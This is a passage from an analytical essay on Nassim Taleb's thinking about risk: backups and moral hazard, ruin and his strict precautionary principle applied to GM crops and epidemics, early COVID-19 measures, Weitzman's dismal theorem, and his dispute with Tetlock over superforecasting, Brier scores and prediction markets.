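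People may also take less care when they expect someone else to catch a mistake, or take more risks because of the extra safety. NASA's managers kept launching space shuttles despite damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, partly because each joint had a second seal. In January 1986 both seals in one joint failed, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart. These risks are good reasons to check how people will behave around a backup, but they don't show that backups usually do harm. At Fukushima, for example, the surviving generator protected two reactors.

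The most common objection is that slack costs money every year. Since the blackout, Spain's grid operator has kept more gas-fired stations running to control voltage, and customers pay for them. Frame, Gerardi and Willen also write that a stress test harsh enough to prevent any failure of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might have cost more than the stability was worth.

The government put $187.5 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, about 3.6 percent of the $5.2 trillion in mortgages that they owned or guaranteed. If we assume that shareholders' money costs five percentage points a year more than borrowed money, holding that much extra capital would have cost roughly $9.4 billion a year, or 0.18 percent of the mortgages. Before the crisis, studies found that borrowers paid 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points less on loans that the companies could buy than on larger ones. The cost of the extra capital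 could therefore have used up most of that discount. Whether the capital would have been worth its cost depends partly on how often house prices fall by 18 percent nationwide.

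## Ruin and the precautionary principle

Reserves and spare capacity help only people who survive a shock and can rebuild. Taleb treats ruin separately because recovery is impossible, as when a gambler has no money left to bet or a species dies out.

### How small risks of ruin accumulate

Suppose an activity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin each time people do it. The chance of surviving 1,000 repetitions is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, and the chance of surviving 5,000 is below 1 percent. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, point out that anyone who accepts one such risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

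This holds only if the chance stays roughly constant. If people learn from each attempt and halve the risk each time, the total chance of ruin never passes 0.2 percent. The argument is strong against a habit but weaker against something people do once or steadily make safer.

Repeating a gamble also separates the average result from what usually happens to one person. Suppose a gamble has a 99 percent chance of increasing a player's wealth by 10 percent and a 1 percent chance of wiping it out. If 10,000 people each stake $100 once, they end up with an average of $108.90. About 100 of them lose everything, and the others could easily compensate them.

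Suppose they all stake everything 100 times in a row. The average rises to about $504,000, but 63 percent of the players have nothing and the rest have $1.4 million each. After 1,000 rounds, probably nobody has anything, although the calculated average is even higher.

A process is ergodic if the average across many people at one moment matches one person's average over a long time. A repeated gamble that risks ruin is not ergodic, so the group's average is a bad guide for anyone who keeps playing. Humanity is in the position of the single player, because it has no other planets to share the losses with.

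### When precaution should override everything else

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against a serious danger before science has proved it exists. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that give germs new abilities, calls this version relatively weak because it would not necessarily rule out a risky activity.

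Taleb wrote the 2014 paper with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam of the New England Complex Systems Institute. Their version of the precautionary principle is much stricter, but they apply it to far fewer cases. They argue that if people suspect an action could severely harm the whole public, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe. The burden of proof is on the action's supporters.

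Taleb and his co-authors apply the precautionary principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system and destroy it irreversibly, such as the extinction of humanity. For local harm, they recommend comparing costs and benefits as usual. Critics often say that a precautionary person could never cross the road, but Taleb and his co-authors answer that one pedestrian's death doesn't cause others, so road accidents can't end a civilisation.

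Taleb and his colleagues give two reasons for applying the precautionary principle strictly to risks of ruin. First, evidence of ruin arrives too late to be useful. Second, they treat permanent harm as an infinite loss, so any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

The second reason would also rule out risks that are worth taking. In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a critic from the New England Skeptical Society imagines an experiment that could lead to cheap, clean fusion power but has a one in a trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. The critic would take that chance. The expected loss is less than a hundredth of a life if we count only the 8 billion people alive today, and about 1,000 lives if a thousand trillion people would otherwise live in the future. People can disagree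 about which figure to use, but both are finite.

Doing without fusion power might also carry a tiny chance of ruin, for example through climate change. If every such chance counts as an infinite loss, using fusion and doing without it are equally bad, and the calculation can't rank them. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. That is sensible, but it is a judgement about probability. The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be alive to examine the record on a planet that hadn't survived.

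### Why they accept nuclear power and reject genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues think governments can weigh the costs and benefits of nuclear power, at least on a small scale. Scientists have studied the risks extensively, and even an enormously damaging accident would fall far short of global harm. They would apply the precautionary principle if nuclear power grew large enough to threaten more than a region. Their paper discloses that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry group, paid Taleb for lecturing in 2011.

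Taleb and his co-authors apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified (GM) crops. They object mainly to transgenic crops, into which scientists have inserted genes from another organism. These plants can breed with wild relatives, after which nobody can recall the genes. In 2014 about 90 percent of American corn and 94 percent of soybeans were GM, so a health problem could reach almost everyone. Farmers also plant the same variety over huge areas, as Irish farmers did with potatoes before the famine of the 1840s.

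Taleb and colleagues argue that genetic engineering does more than speed up what farmers have always done. In traditional breeding, they argue, a harmful variation usually dies out locally before it can spread, whereas an engineered variety can cover much of the world within a few years. They exempt vaccines, and antibiotics used on a limited scale, because they see no comparable risk to the whole system.

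Trevor Charles, who reviewed the paper's biology, objected that farmers can and do grow single crops over large areas without genetic engineering. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) agreed that the two were distinct but said GM crops had helped to promote single-crop farming. Charles also asked which techniques counted as genetic modification.

Taleb's critics cited a 2004 ranking by the American National Academy of Sciences of how likely different techniques were to cause unintended genetic changes. Three of the four riskiest techniques involved genetic engineering, but the riskiest was mutation breeding, in which breeders expose plants to radiation or chemicals. One way of inserting genes from a close relative ranked as safer than ordinary cross-pollination between close relatives. The ranking therefore gives little support for treating genetic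 engineering as a separate category of risk. Taleb and colleagues replied that the ranking concerned genes, and that they were more worried about effects on ecosystems.

### What thirty years of GM crops can show

The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. It also acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics* reports that more than 130 European Union research projects reached a similar conclusion about the technology.

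Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Genetically modified foods and human health*, compared when countries authorised GM foods with later rates of cancer and other diseases, and found no consistent link. This is a coarse test, because the year of authorisation is a poor measure of how much GM food people ate. Favaratto, Gleim and Smyth (2026), in *The global scientific consensus on genetically modified crop risk assessments*, report that none of 4,485 safety assessments in 72 countries found an increased risk. However, they estimated the number of assessments for each crop by counting approvals, which weakens the finding because the count would leave out any assessment that ended in refusal.

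Taleb could accept all these findings without changing his mind. An activity with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing global ruin each year has a 97 percent chance of not causing it in thirty years, so thirty safe years are hardly any evidence against such a risk.

Scientists have found no local ecosystem collapses caused by engineered genes, which weakens the reason for suspecting that these genes could cause ruin. If they could cause collapses that follow a power law with an α of 1, a collapse a thousand times smaller than a global catastrophe would be a thousand times more common, so there should have been some local collapses by now. This evidence does not rule out a catastrophe with no smaller ones before it, but the same is true of new conventional crop varieties.

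The paper's case that genes can spread is also much stronger than its case that harm can. Invasive species are a closer comparison, and the critic from the New England Skeptical Society points out that they can devastate an ecosystem without ending it, since a new balance develops. The same critic uses Taleb's own idea of fragility to argue that many small releases of GM crops need not add up to ruin, just as a hundred falls from one foot do not add up to a fall from a hundred feet.

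### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle "forbids the very steps that it requires" (quoted in *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*). Banning a technology also has dangers, so a rule against taking risks would forbid both the technology and the ban.

Scientists engineered golden rice, the best-known case, to contain a substance that the body turns into vitamin A, which many poor children lack. *From disagreements to dialogue* quotes one of its inventors, Ingo Potrykus, who blames opponents of GM crops for millions of avoidable cases of blindness and death. Taleb and colleagues reply that governments can fortify ordinary food with vitamins. They compare using the threat of famine to defend GM crops to urging poor people to play Russian roulette.

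Suppose a ban on a crop caused 10,000 deaths a year. If only people now alive count, the crop would need to have at least a 1 in 800,000 chance each year of killing everyone to justify the ban. Taleb and colleagues reject this kind of comparison, but anyone who supports the ban must either think the chance is that high or give great weight to future generations.

Meeting the burden of proof is also expensive. Regulating one new GM trait costs about $43 million, according to an estimate that Favaratto and colleagues cite. Large companies, which Taleb and his co-authors distrust, can afford this more easily than small ones.

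Taleb and his co-authors reply that Sunstein does not separate local harm from global ruin. The damage from a ban is local, and the world can recover from it. They also advise removing a source of danger rather than adding a remedy, because a remedy has its own side effects. Their reply answers Sunstein's objection when only one choice could lead to ruin. It is much less helpful for experiments that make a virus spread more easily, because the virus could escape and start a pandemic, but a ban could block results that would help to prevent one.

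### The record of 72 epidemics

Epidemics fit the criteria of the 2014 paper much better than crops do, because the harm itself spreads. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which had killed roughly 130,000 people by then. Half killed fewer than about 76,000 people, but the average death toll was 4.9 million, largely because the Black Death killed perhaps 137 million.

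Cirillo and Taleb studied epidemics with the same method they had used for wars. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they estimated α at about 0.6, close to the figure for wars. Their corrected average was 7 million deaths per epidemic. They concluded that governments should not base precautions on the average outcome of an epidemiological model.

Death tolls for old epidemics are unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb varied every figure at random by up to 20 percent and separately removed up to seven epidemics, repeating each exercise 10,000 times. The tail of the distribution always stayed extremely fat. But 20 percent is small compared with the uncertainty in the data, since their table puts deaths from the 1918 influenza between 17 million and 100 million. They also report that using the lowest or the highest figures throughout doesn't change their conclusions.

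Missing epidemics are a bigger problem. The table lists only ten from the more than 1,700 years before the Black Death, and 61 from the seven centuries since. If historians forgot the moderately large epidemics and remembered the worst, the tail will look fatter than it was. Even if the data are right, the estimate is imprecise. Given its standard error, α could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.4 and 1.7.

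Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution fits all 72 epidemics well. A power law was an adequate substitute only for the 21 largest, and its exponent kept rising as he raised the minimum size for including an epidemic in the fit. Artificial data he drew from the log-normal reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law. A log-normal has a finite average, so he considered the claim of an infinite average unproven.

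Corral's objection has limited importance for policy, because his curve and Cirillo and Taleb's, though different, both imply that the past average is too low. His fitted log-normal has an average of about 14 million deaths when any toll above 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020, is counted as 7.7 billion. That is nearly three times the recorded average and twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure.

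### Acting early in 2020

Taleb explains how an epidemic can have a thin-tailed growth rate and a fat-tailed death toll. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and grows at an unknown rate g, so that there are e^(gt) cases after t days, and that g averages 10 percent a day, with high values exponentially less likely. The chance of more than x cases after t days is then x^(−10/t). This is a power law with an α of 2 after five days, 1 after ten and 0.5 after twenty. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but the calculation shows why early action can make the tail thinner as well as reduce the average.

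Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) published *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* on January 26, 2020, when China had reported about 2,000 cases of the new coronavirus. They urged governments to restrict travel before anyone knew how dangerous the virus was. They warned that early estimates of its spread would be too low, because a few people infect very many others and a small sample can miss them. They also expected a mass outbreak to produce too many cases to trace and isolate individually. Restrictions would cost something, they wrote, but failing to impose them "will eventually cost everything", in this outbreak or a later one.

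They also claimed that practically all the uncertainty made the problem potentially worse, which was too strong. Deaths lag behind cases, which makes a disease look milder than it is, but doctors also miss mild cases early on, which makes it look deadlier. Evidence Aid's *How worried should we be about the Novel Coronavirus?* considered quarantines essential but raised practical objections to sealing off cities. For example, people would leave by back roads and hide their symptoms.

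Travel limits alone achieved little. An early study in *Science* estimated that closing off Wuhan delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, although it cut cases reaching other countries by nearly 80 percent for a few weeks. Italy stopped flights from China on January 31 and had Europe's first large outbreak three weeks later, since travellers could still arrive by other routes.

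Countries did much better when they combined closed borders with early measures at home. New Zealand shut its border to most foreigners on March 19, 2020, and locked down within a week. By the end of 2021 it had recorded about 50 COVID-19 deaths among 5 million people. Its success is hard to copy because it is a remote island country and had few cases when it acted. The policy left many citizens stranded abroad and closed the country to tourists for two years.

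Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry reported in November 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That figure comes from a model, so it is uncertain. The inquiry also concluded that earlier, milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Early precaution can therefore reduce the time spent under restrictions as well as the number of deaths.

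*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which Taleb co-wrote, claims that most of the trillions spent on the pandemic could have been saved if the authorities had understood masks. If one mask blocks half the virus, two people wearing masks block three-quarters, and the chance of infection may fall by even more. Asking people to wear masks has a much smaller effect. In a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, a campaign that raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 percent reduced symptomatic infections by about 9 percent.

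The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly one person in 500. That would make it the sixth deadliest on Cirillo and Taleb's list, but it was not ruin. The strict precautionary principle, which rules out cost-benefit analysis, therefore did not fit COVID-19.

A cost-benefit analysis could have justified early action anyway. Suppose a few weeks of travel restrictions cost the world $100 billion, and governments impose them for ten alarms for every one that would become a pandemic, for a total of $1 trillion. The International Monetary Fund put the output lost to COVID-19 at nearly $14 trillion, so the restrictions would pay for themselves if they had at least about a 7 percent chance of stopping the real pandemic. That chance is hard to know, but what happened in 2020 suggests it would be very low without strong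 domestic measures.

### Weitzman, Nordhaus and the climate

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman also argued that a small chance of catastrophe can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. He called this argument the dismal theorem and presented it in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), which appeared in a journal in 2009.

Scientists are uncertain how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. If they have to estimate the spread of a bell curve from limited data, their best forecast is a curve with fatter tails than the bell curve, because the true spread may be larger than it seems. Weitzman showed that more data does not remove this problem.

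The argument then relies on an assumption economists often make, that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the income. If each further halving of future income is half as likely as the one before, it adds twice as much to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, so the total grows without limit. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to make the future slightly safer.

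Weitzman did not take the result literally. Setting a floor under future income makes the total finite, but the total then depends on the floor. In this example, lowering the floor from a thousandth of today's income to a millionth multiplies the total by about a thousand, and nobody has data on what life at either level would be worth.

William Nordhaus of Yale, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but thought that Weitzman's theorem holds only under limited conditions (Nordhaus 2010). He had earlier given the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions, they should pay however small the chance of a collision. Nordhaus also stressed that people can learn as the planet warms and change their policies in time to avoid the worst.

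The asteroid is a good objection to the infinite result, much as the fusion experiment is to Taleb's paper. Learning is a less reassuring answer, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and people may discover a disaster only after it is unavoidable. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details.

Taleb and colleagues argue that distrust of climate models is a reason to cut emissions faster, though people who distrust the models often take that as a reason to do less. If the models are unreliable, warming could be much worse than they predict as well as milder, and an underestimate would do far more damage than an overestimate. How much faster to cut emissions is harder to settle, because stopping all use of fossil fuels at once would cut off much of the fertiliser and transport that feed the world.

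## The dispute with forecasting researchers

To decide which threats to guard against first, people need some idea of how likely each one is. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent decades measuring how well people make such estimates. Taleb admired Tetlock's early results and wrote a paper with him in 2013, but later called Tetlock's best-known project a "masquerade".

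### The experts who barely beat chance

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from nearly 300 specialists. He found that a small group did a little better than chance, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) recounts. He called them foxes, who know many things, as opposed to hedgehogs, who know one big thing. People often say he found the experts no better than a chimp throwing darts, which leaves out the foxes.

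Taleb praised this work in *The Black Swan* because it showed that political experts were poorly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time.

American intelligence agencies responded to the book by paying for research into better forecasting, according to Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*. From 2011, their research agency, IARPA, ran a tournament in which teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project trained volunteers to avoid common biases, put them in teams, moved the best into elite teams of "superforecasters", and used formulas to combine the volunteers' answers.

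### How the tournament kept score

The tournament used the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its simplest form, it is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1.

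The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who says 70 percent will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. A forecaster who exaggerates to 90 percent or retreats to 50 percent will average 0.25.

IARPA chose questions that its experts judged beforehand to be between 10 and 90 percent likely, such as whether the Assad regime in Syria would collapse in 2013. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the Good Judgment Project's average error scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of an official control group, rival research teams, and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

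The tournament's results are strong evidence that some people forecast near-term political events much better than others. They provide little evidence about the events that concern Taleb, because the tournament left out anything its experts thought less than 10 percent likely.

### The paper they wrote together

Taleb and Tetlock (2013) argued in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* that yes-or-no questions are a poor substitute for most real exposures, whose size can vary enormously. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* reprints their example of the First World War. A few observers saw that the great powers might go to war and would have earned excellent Brier scores on whether war would come, but virtually nobody expected it to kill 20 million people.

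Taleb accepted that people can learn to answer binary questions well. In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, a related working paper, he explains that quick feedback helps forecasters improve and that no single mistake can ruin their record. A long record of binary forecasts is a good test of skill at binary forecasting because luck is unlikely to produce a high score over many questions. For example, the chance of getting 750 or more heads in 1,000 coin flips is below one in 10^18. He worried that people who got better at these questions might overlook their exposure to catastrophes.

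Taleb and Tetlock disagree about why their collaboration ended. Tetlock wrote on Twitter in 2020 that they split over his view that setting sensible priorities requires putting probabilities on tail risks. He said he had invited Taleb to help IARPA design exercises sensitive to such risks. In *Smear Campaign Superspreaders*, Taleb says he declined because the agency wanted binary forecasts of fat-tailed variables, which their joint paper had warned against, and because he does not take money from governments.

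### What a calibrated probability leaves out

Suppose two threats each have a 1 percent chance a year of killing more than a million people. For the first, death tolls above a million follow a power law with an α of 3 and average 1.5 million. For the second, α is 1.1 and the average is 11 million. A forecaster who says 1 percent for both is calibrated and can expect the same Brier score on each, even though the first threat kills an average of 15,000 people a year and the second 110,000.

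As with the risky business ventures, probability and expected harm can move in opposite directions, so someone who correctly lowers their estimate of the probability could wrongly conclude that the danger has shrunk.

Taleb also objects to the Brier score. A forecaster who misses a disaster loses at most one point, whether it kills a thousand people or a hundred million. Ignoring rare events also barely worsens a forecaster's score. If an event has a 1 percent chance, someone who always says 1 percent will average 0.0099, and someone who always says zero will average 0.0100. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) also criticises the usual measures for neither penalising forecasters enough for ignoring tail risks nor rewarding them much for foreseeing a Black Swan.

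### Forecasting COVID-19

The dispute widened in June 2020, when the organisers of a debate on pandemic forecasting invited Taleb and John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, to explain their opposing views. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) described the plan to publish both pieces in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Taleb expanded his with Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo, and the journal published it in 2022.

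Their paper, *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argues against predicting a death toll with one number. In one example, a high-variance log-normal distribution, 85 percent of outcomes fall below the mean and half fall below 13 percent of it. A forecaster who correctly states the mean will usually seem to have predicted too many deaths, so Taleb and his co-authors think the critics who mock such misses are as mistaken as the forecasters. As a rule of thumb, they treat any variable with an α of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice.

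They add that nobody should score a warning as if it were a forecast. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, the American government's leading infectious disease expert, said that the country could reach 100,000 new infections a day. He wanted people to act so that it wouldn't. (It did, in November.)

The same paper calls superforecasting a masquerade. It objects to using "sports-like" tournaments to estimate the chances of extreme events when extreme value theory exists for that purpose.

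Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agreed that the forecasts had been bad. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in the state of Georgia within a month of its reopening, and 896 people died. But they thought Taleb was attacking a straw man, because serious modellers already estimate the whole range of outcomes.

Ioannidis and colleagues disagreed with Taleb mainly about the cost of precaution. Taleb and his co-authors had compared waiting for more evidence to waiting for a fire before buying insurance. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that insurance makes sense only at a reasonable price, and that a long lockdown might cost more than the house. They also asked whether people should prepare for a worst case with a 0.1 percent chance or a 0.001 percent chance, and at what cost. They argued that governments using extreme forecasts of COVID-19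 deaths should also use extreme forecasts of the harm from lockdowns, such as an estimated 1.4 million extra deaths from tuberculosis by 2025.

Taleb and his co-authors also disliked lockdowns, which they blamed on the failure to quarantine travellers early. So the two sides were closer on long lockdowns than their tone suggests. They disagreed more about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

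Taleb was closer to the truth about the size of the danger. Ioannidis and colleagues wrote when about 450,000 people had died, and suggested that the virus might resemble one that now causes colds. The World Health Organization estimated that the toll had reached about 15 million by the end of 2021. Ioannidis and colleagues had acknowledged that millions might die in a later wave, but put much more weight on the danger of overreacting.

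They were largely right about the forecasts. According to *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two-thirds of the models that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed did worse than simply assuming that case numbers would stay the same. Ioannidis and colleagues recommended using ranges instead of single numbers, but this did not solve the problem. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined 9.7 million forecasts for one to four weeks ahead. During the growth phases of three large waves, ranges meant to contain the result 95 percent of the time did so less than half the time.

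In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with Taleb that "point forecasts are close to useless", but added that forecasting a whole distribution is very hard.

### Tetlock's reply

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), answered that they had never meant the tournaments to measure tails. IARPA wanted to improve analysts' judgements about the near future, and its questions had to resolve quickly so that forecasters could learn from the results. They compared Taleb to someone who dismisses a method that improves eyesight by 30 percent because people still can't see predators miles away. They also argued that short-term forecasts might give early warning of larger dangers. For example, a run of small naval clashes in the South China Sea could be a sign of a bigger war.

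For rare events, forecasting researchers would replace the Brier score with a logarithmic score. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who gave a zero chance to something that then happened receives an infinite penalty. This addresses the complaint that the Brier score lets people ignore rare events, but the penalty does not depend on how large the disaster is.

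Tetlock and colleagues also tried to show that the two programmes fit together. Forecasters rate how likely each threat is, and policymakers decide how high a rating has to be before they sound the alarm. A lower threshold catches more real threats but causes more false alarms. The table gives their rough illustration of this trade-off for superforecasters and ordinary forecasters.

| Share of real threats caught | Harmless cases that cause a false alarm, superforecasters | Harmless cases that cause a false alarm, ordinary forecasters |
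|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The forecasting researchers see superforecasting as a way to get fewer false alarms at any threshold for acting, and Taleb's work as an argument for a low threshold. Their figures support Taleb's position more than they acknowledge. Superforecasters cut false alarms by about half when policymakers want to catch half the real threats, but by only about a sixteenth when policymakers want to catch 99 percent. Someone who insists on catching nearly every threat therefore gains little from better forecasters, but also has to respond to nine out of ten harmless cases, which no government has the resources to do.

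Taleb and his co-authors had written that some risk claims are frivolous, just as some lawsuits are, and that they would limit precaution to dangers that multiply and threaten a whole system. Tetlock and colleagues' most important objection is that separating frivolous claims from serious ones takes a judgement of probability, whether or not anyone states it. Without that judgement, they argue, anybody with a frightening story could veto any technology.

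One of the researchers' examples is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. This would be irreversible and threaten everyone, so limiting the advice to systemic dangers does not exclude it. People ignore the danger because they think it is almost impossible.

Tetlock and colleagues also ask what a sensible American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 after revising the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 percent. If the possible loss stayed the same, precautions would have become worth about ten times as much.

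In return, they conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of training forecasters to fall towards zero as events become rarer. Nobody knew how rare an event had to be before the benefit disappeared, because nobody had tested superforecasters on such events. It might take centuries to find out who was well calibrated.

### The 2023 rejoinder

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, apologised for not answering most of these points, which they said earlier papers already covered. They concentrated on the difference between a probability and an expected harm. If P(x) is the chance that a loss exceeds x, the expected loss from events larger than K is

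K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

For a Pareto loss that starts at 1, with an α of 1.5 and a K of 100, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.2. A forecast of P(K) gives only the first term, so it misses two-thirds of the expected loss. As α approaches 1, the forecast misses almost all of the expected loss.

They also showed how a small error in a probability can become a large error in size. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1 percent chance of exceeding some death toll, and the true chance is 2 percent. The toll with a true 1 percent chance of being exceeded is 2^(1/α) times larger, which is 1.26 times if α is 3 but 3.2 times if α is 0.6, roughly its value for epidemics. If the probability is wrong by a factor of ten, the size is wrong by a factor of 2.2 when α is 3 and 46 when α is 0.6.

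Taleb and colleagues go further and say that the error in size can be infinite. In their formula, this happens when the forecaster's uncertainty gives enough weight to probabilities very close to zero, because those correspond to unlimited death tolls. A forecaster with more evidence would have a finite average error, though it could still be huge.

Given these arguments, Taleb is right that a good record on yes-or-no questions does not show that someone can estimate how much harm a fat-tailed threat would do. Tetlock and colleagues do not claim that it does.

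The rejoinder is weaker on whether better probabilities help people make decisions. It challenges Tetlock and colleagues to show that refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent would matter in practice. That change would probably matter only when a decision was close. But the rejoinder doesn't discuss Tetlock and colleagues' own example, a rise from 1 to 10 percent, which could easily change what a government does.

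Taleb and colleagues also ask why, if the superforecasters are so good, they depend on taxpayers and charities instead of getting rich. But taxpayers also fund weather forecasts, which are useful to millions of people. Tetlock and colleagues had challenged Taleb to publish the results of his hedging strategies, and Taleb and colleagues reasonably reply that one trading record cannot prove or disprove a mathematical argument.

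Its closest answer to the objection about hidden probabilities is that "warning is not predicting", and that understanding the shape of a tail is not forecasting. This works fairly well for epidemics, because researchers can estimate the tail from dozens of past ones. The objection still holds for a danger that has never occurred, such as a black hole from a particle accelerator, because there are no past cases from which to estimate a tail and people have to judge how plausible the story is.

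### What later tests found

Later research has strengthened the case for training forecasters, at least for ordinary questions. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 58 percent of the time. About 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgement. They also tended to believe that false statements were true.

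In Friedman's surveys of officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. The surveys measured the officials' intuitions, not the judgements they make at work. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that they were not confident enough.

Overconfidence is a reason to take Taleb's advice seriously, since officials who are wrong four times out of ten when they feel 90 percent sure should not stake much on being right. But the effect of training suggests that overconfidence can be reduced.

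There is much less evidence on rare events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate the chance of global catastrophes and debate their answers. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, and the median expert put it at 6 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates.

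The institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate, so the results did not show whose long-term estimates to trust. An AI did win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts an 8.6 percent chance. A single surprise proves little, because events with a 2.3 percent chance should sometimes happen.

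Testing forecasts of rare events takes many questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 500 independent events a 1 percent chance and another gives each a 0.1 percent chance. The first expects about five to happen and the second expects none or one, so the results would probably show who was closer. Distinguishing a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten-million chance this way would take about five million questions.

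*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasters only by the disasters that happened can discredit even the most skilful one, because someone who predicts a crash every day will have predicted every crash.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests that traders think the event is about 30 percent likely. These prices are often accurate, but asking people directly can be just as accurate. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had the same people trade on world events and state their probabilities. The stated probabilities, combined using a suitable formula, were at least as accurate as the prices.

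In a 2008 passage quoted on Econlib, Taleb wrote that prediction markets "are for fools", although they might work for an election. Robin Hanson, an economist who champions these markets, asked in a comment there whether a claim without evidence deserved a reply. Taleb gave his reasoning in later papers, arguing that a fixed payment cannot protect anyone against a loss of unknown size.

Contracts on different sizes of event partly solve this. For example, a shipping company that loses $100,000 for each day a port stays closed could buy thirty contracts. The first would pay $100,000 if the port closes for at least one day, the second another $100,000 if it closes for at least two, and so on. The payments would match the company's losses for any closure of up to thirty days. The prices would also show the chance of a closure lasting at least one day, at least two, and so on, while a single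 yes-or-no forecast lacks this information about size.

The web essay *Prediction market* explains that a single contract can also pay in proportion to a quantity, such as a company's sales next quarter. Taleb replies that matching an open-ended loss would take an infinite series of bets, and that the result would be an ordinary financial market. A company does not need an infinite series if it can survive closures longer than thirty days. Otherwise, it is still exposed to the longest closures, which traders have few past cases to help them price.
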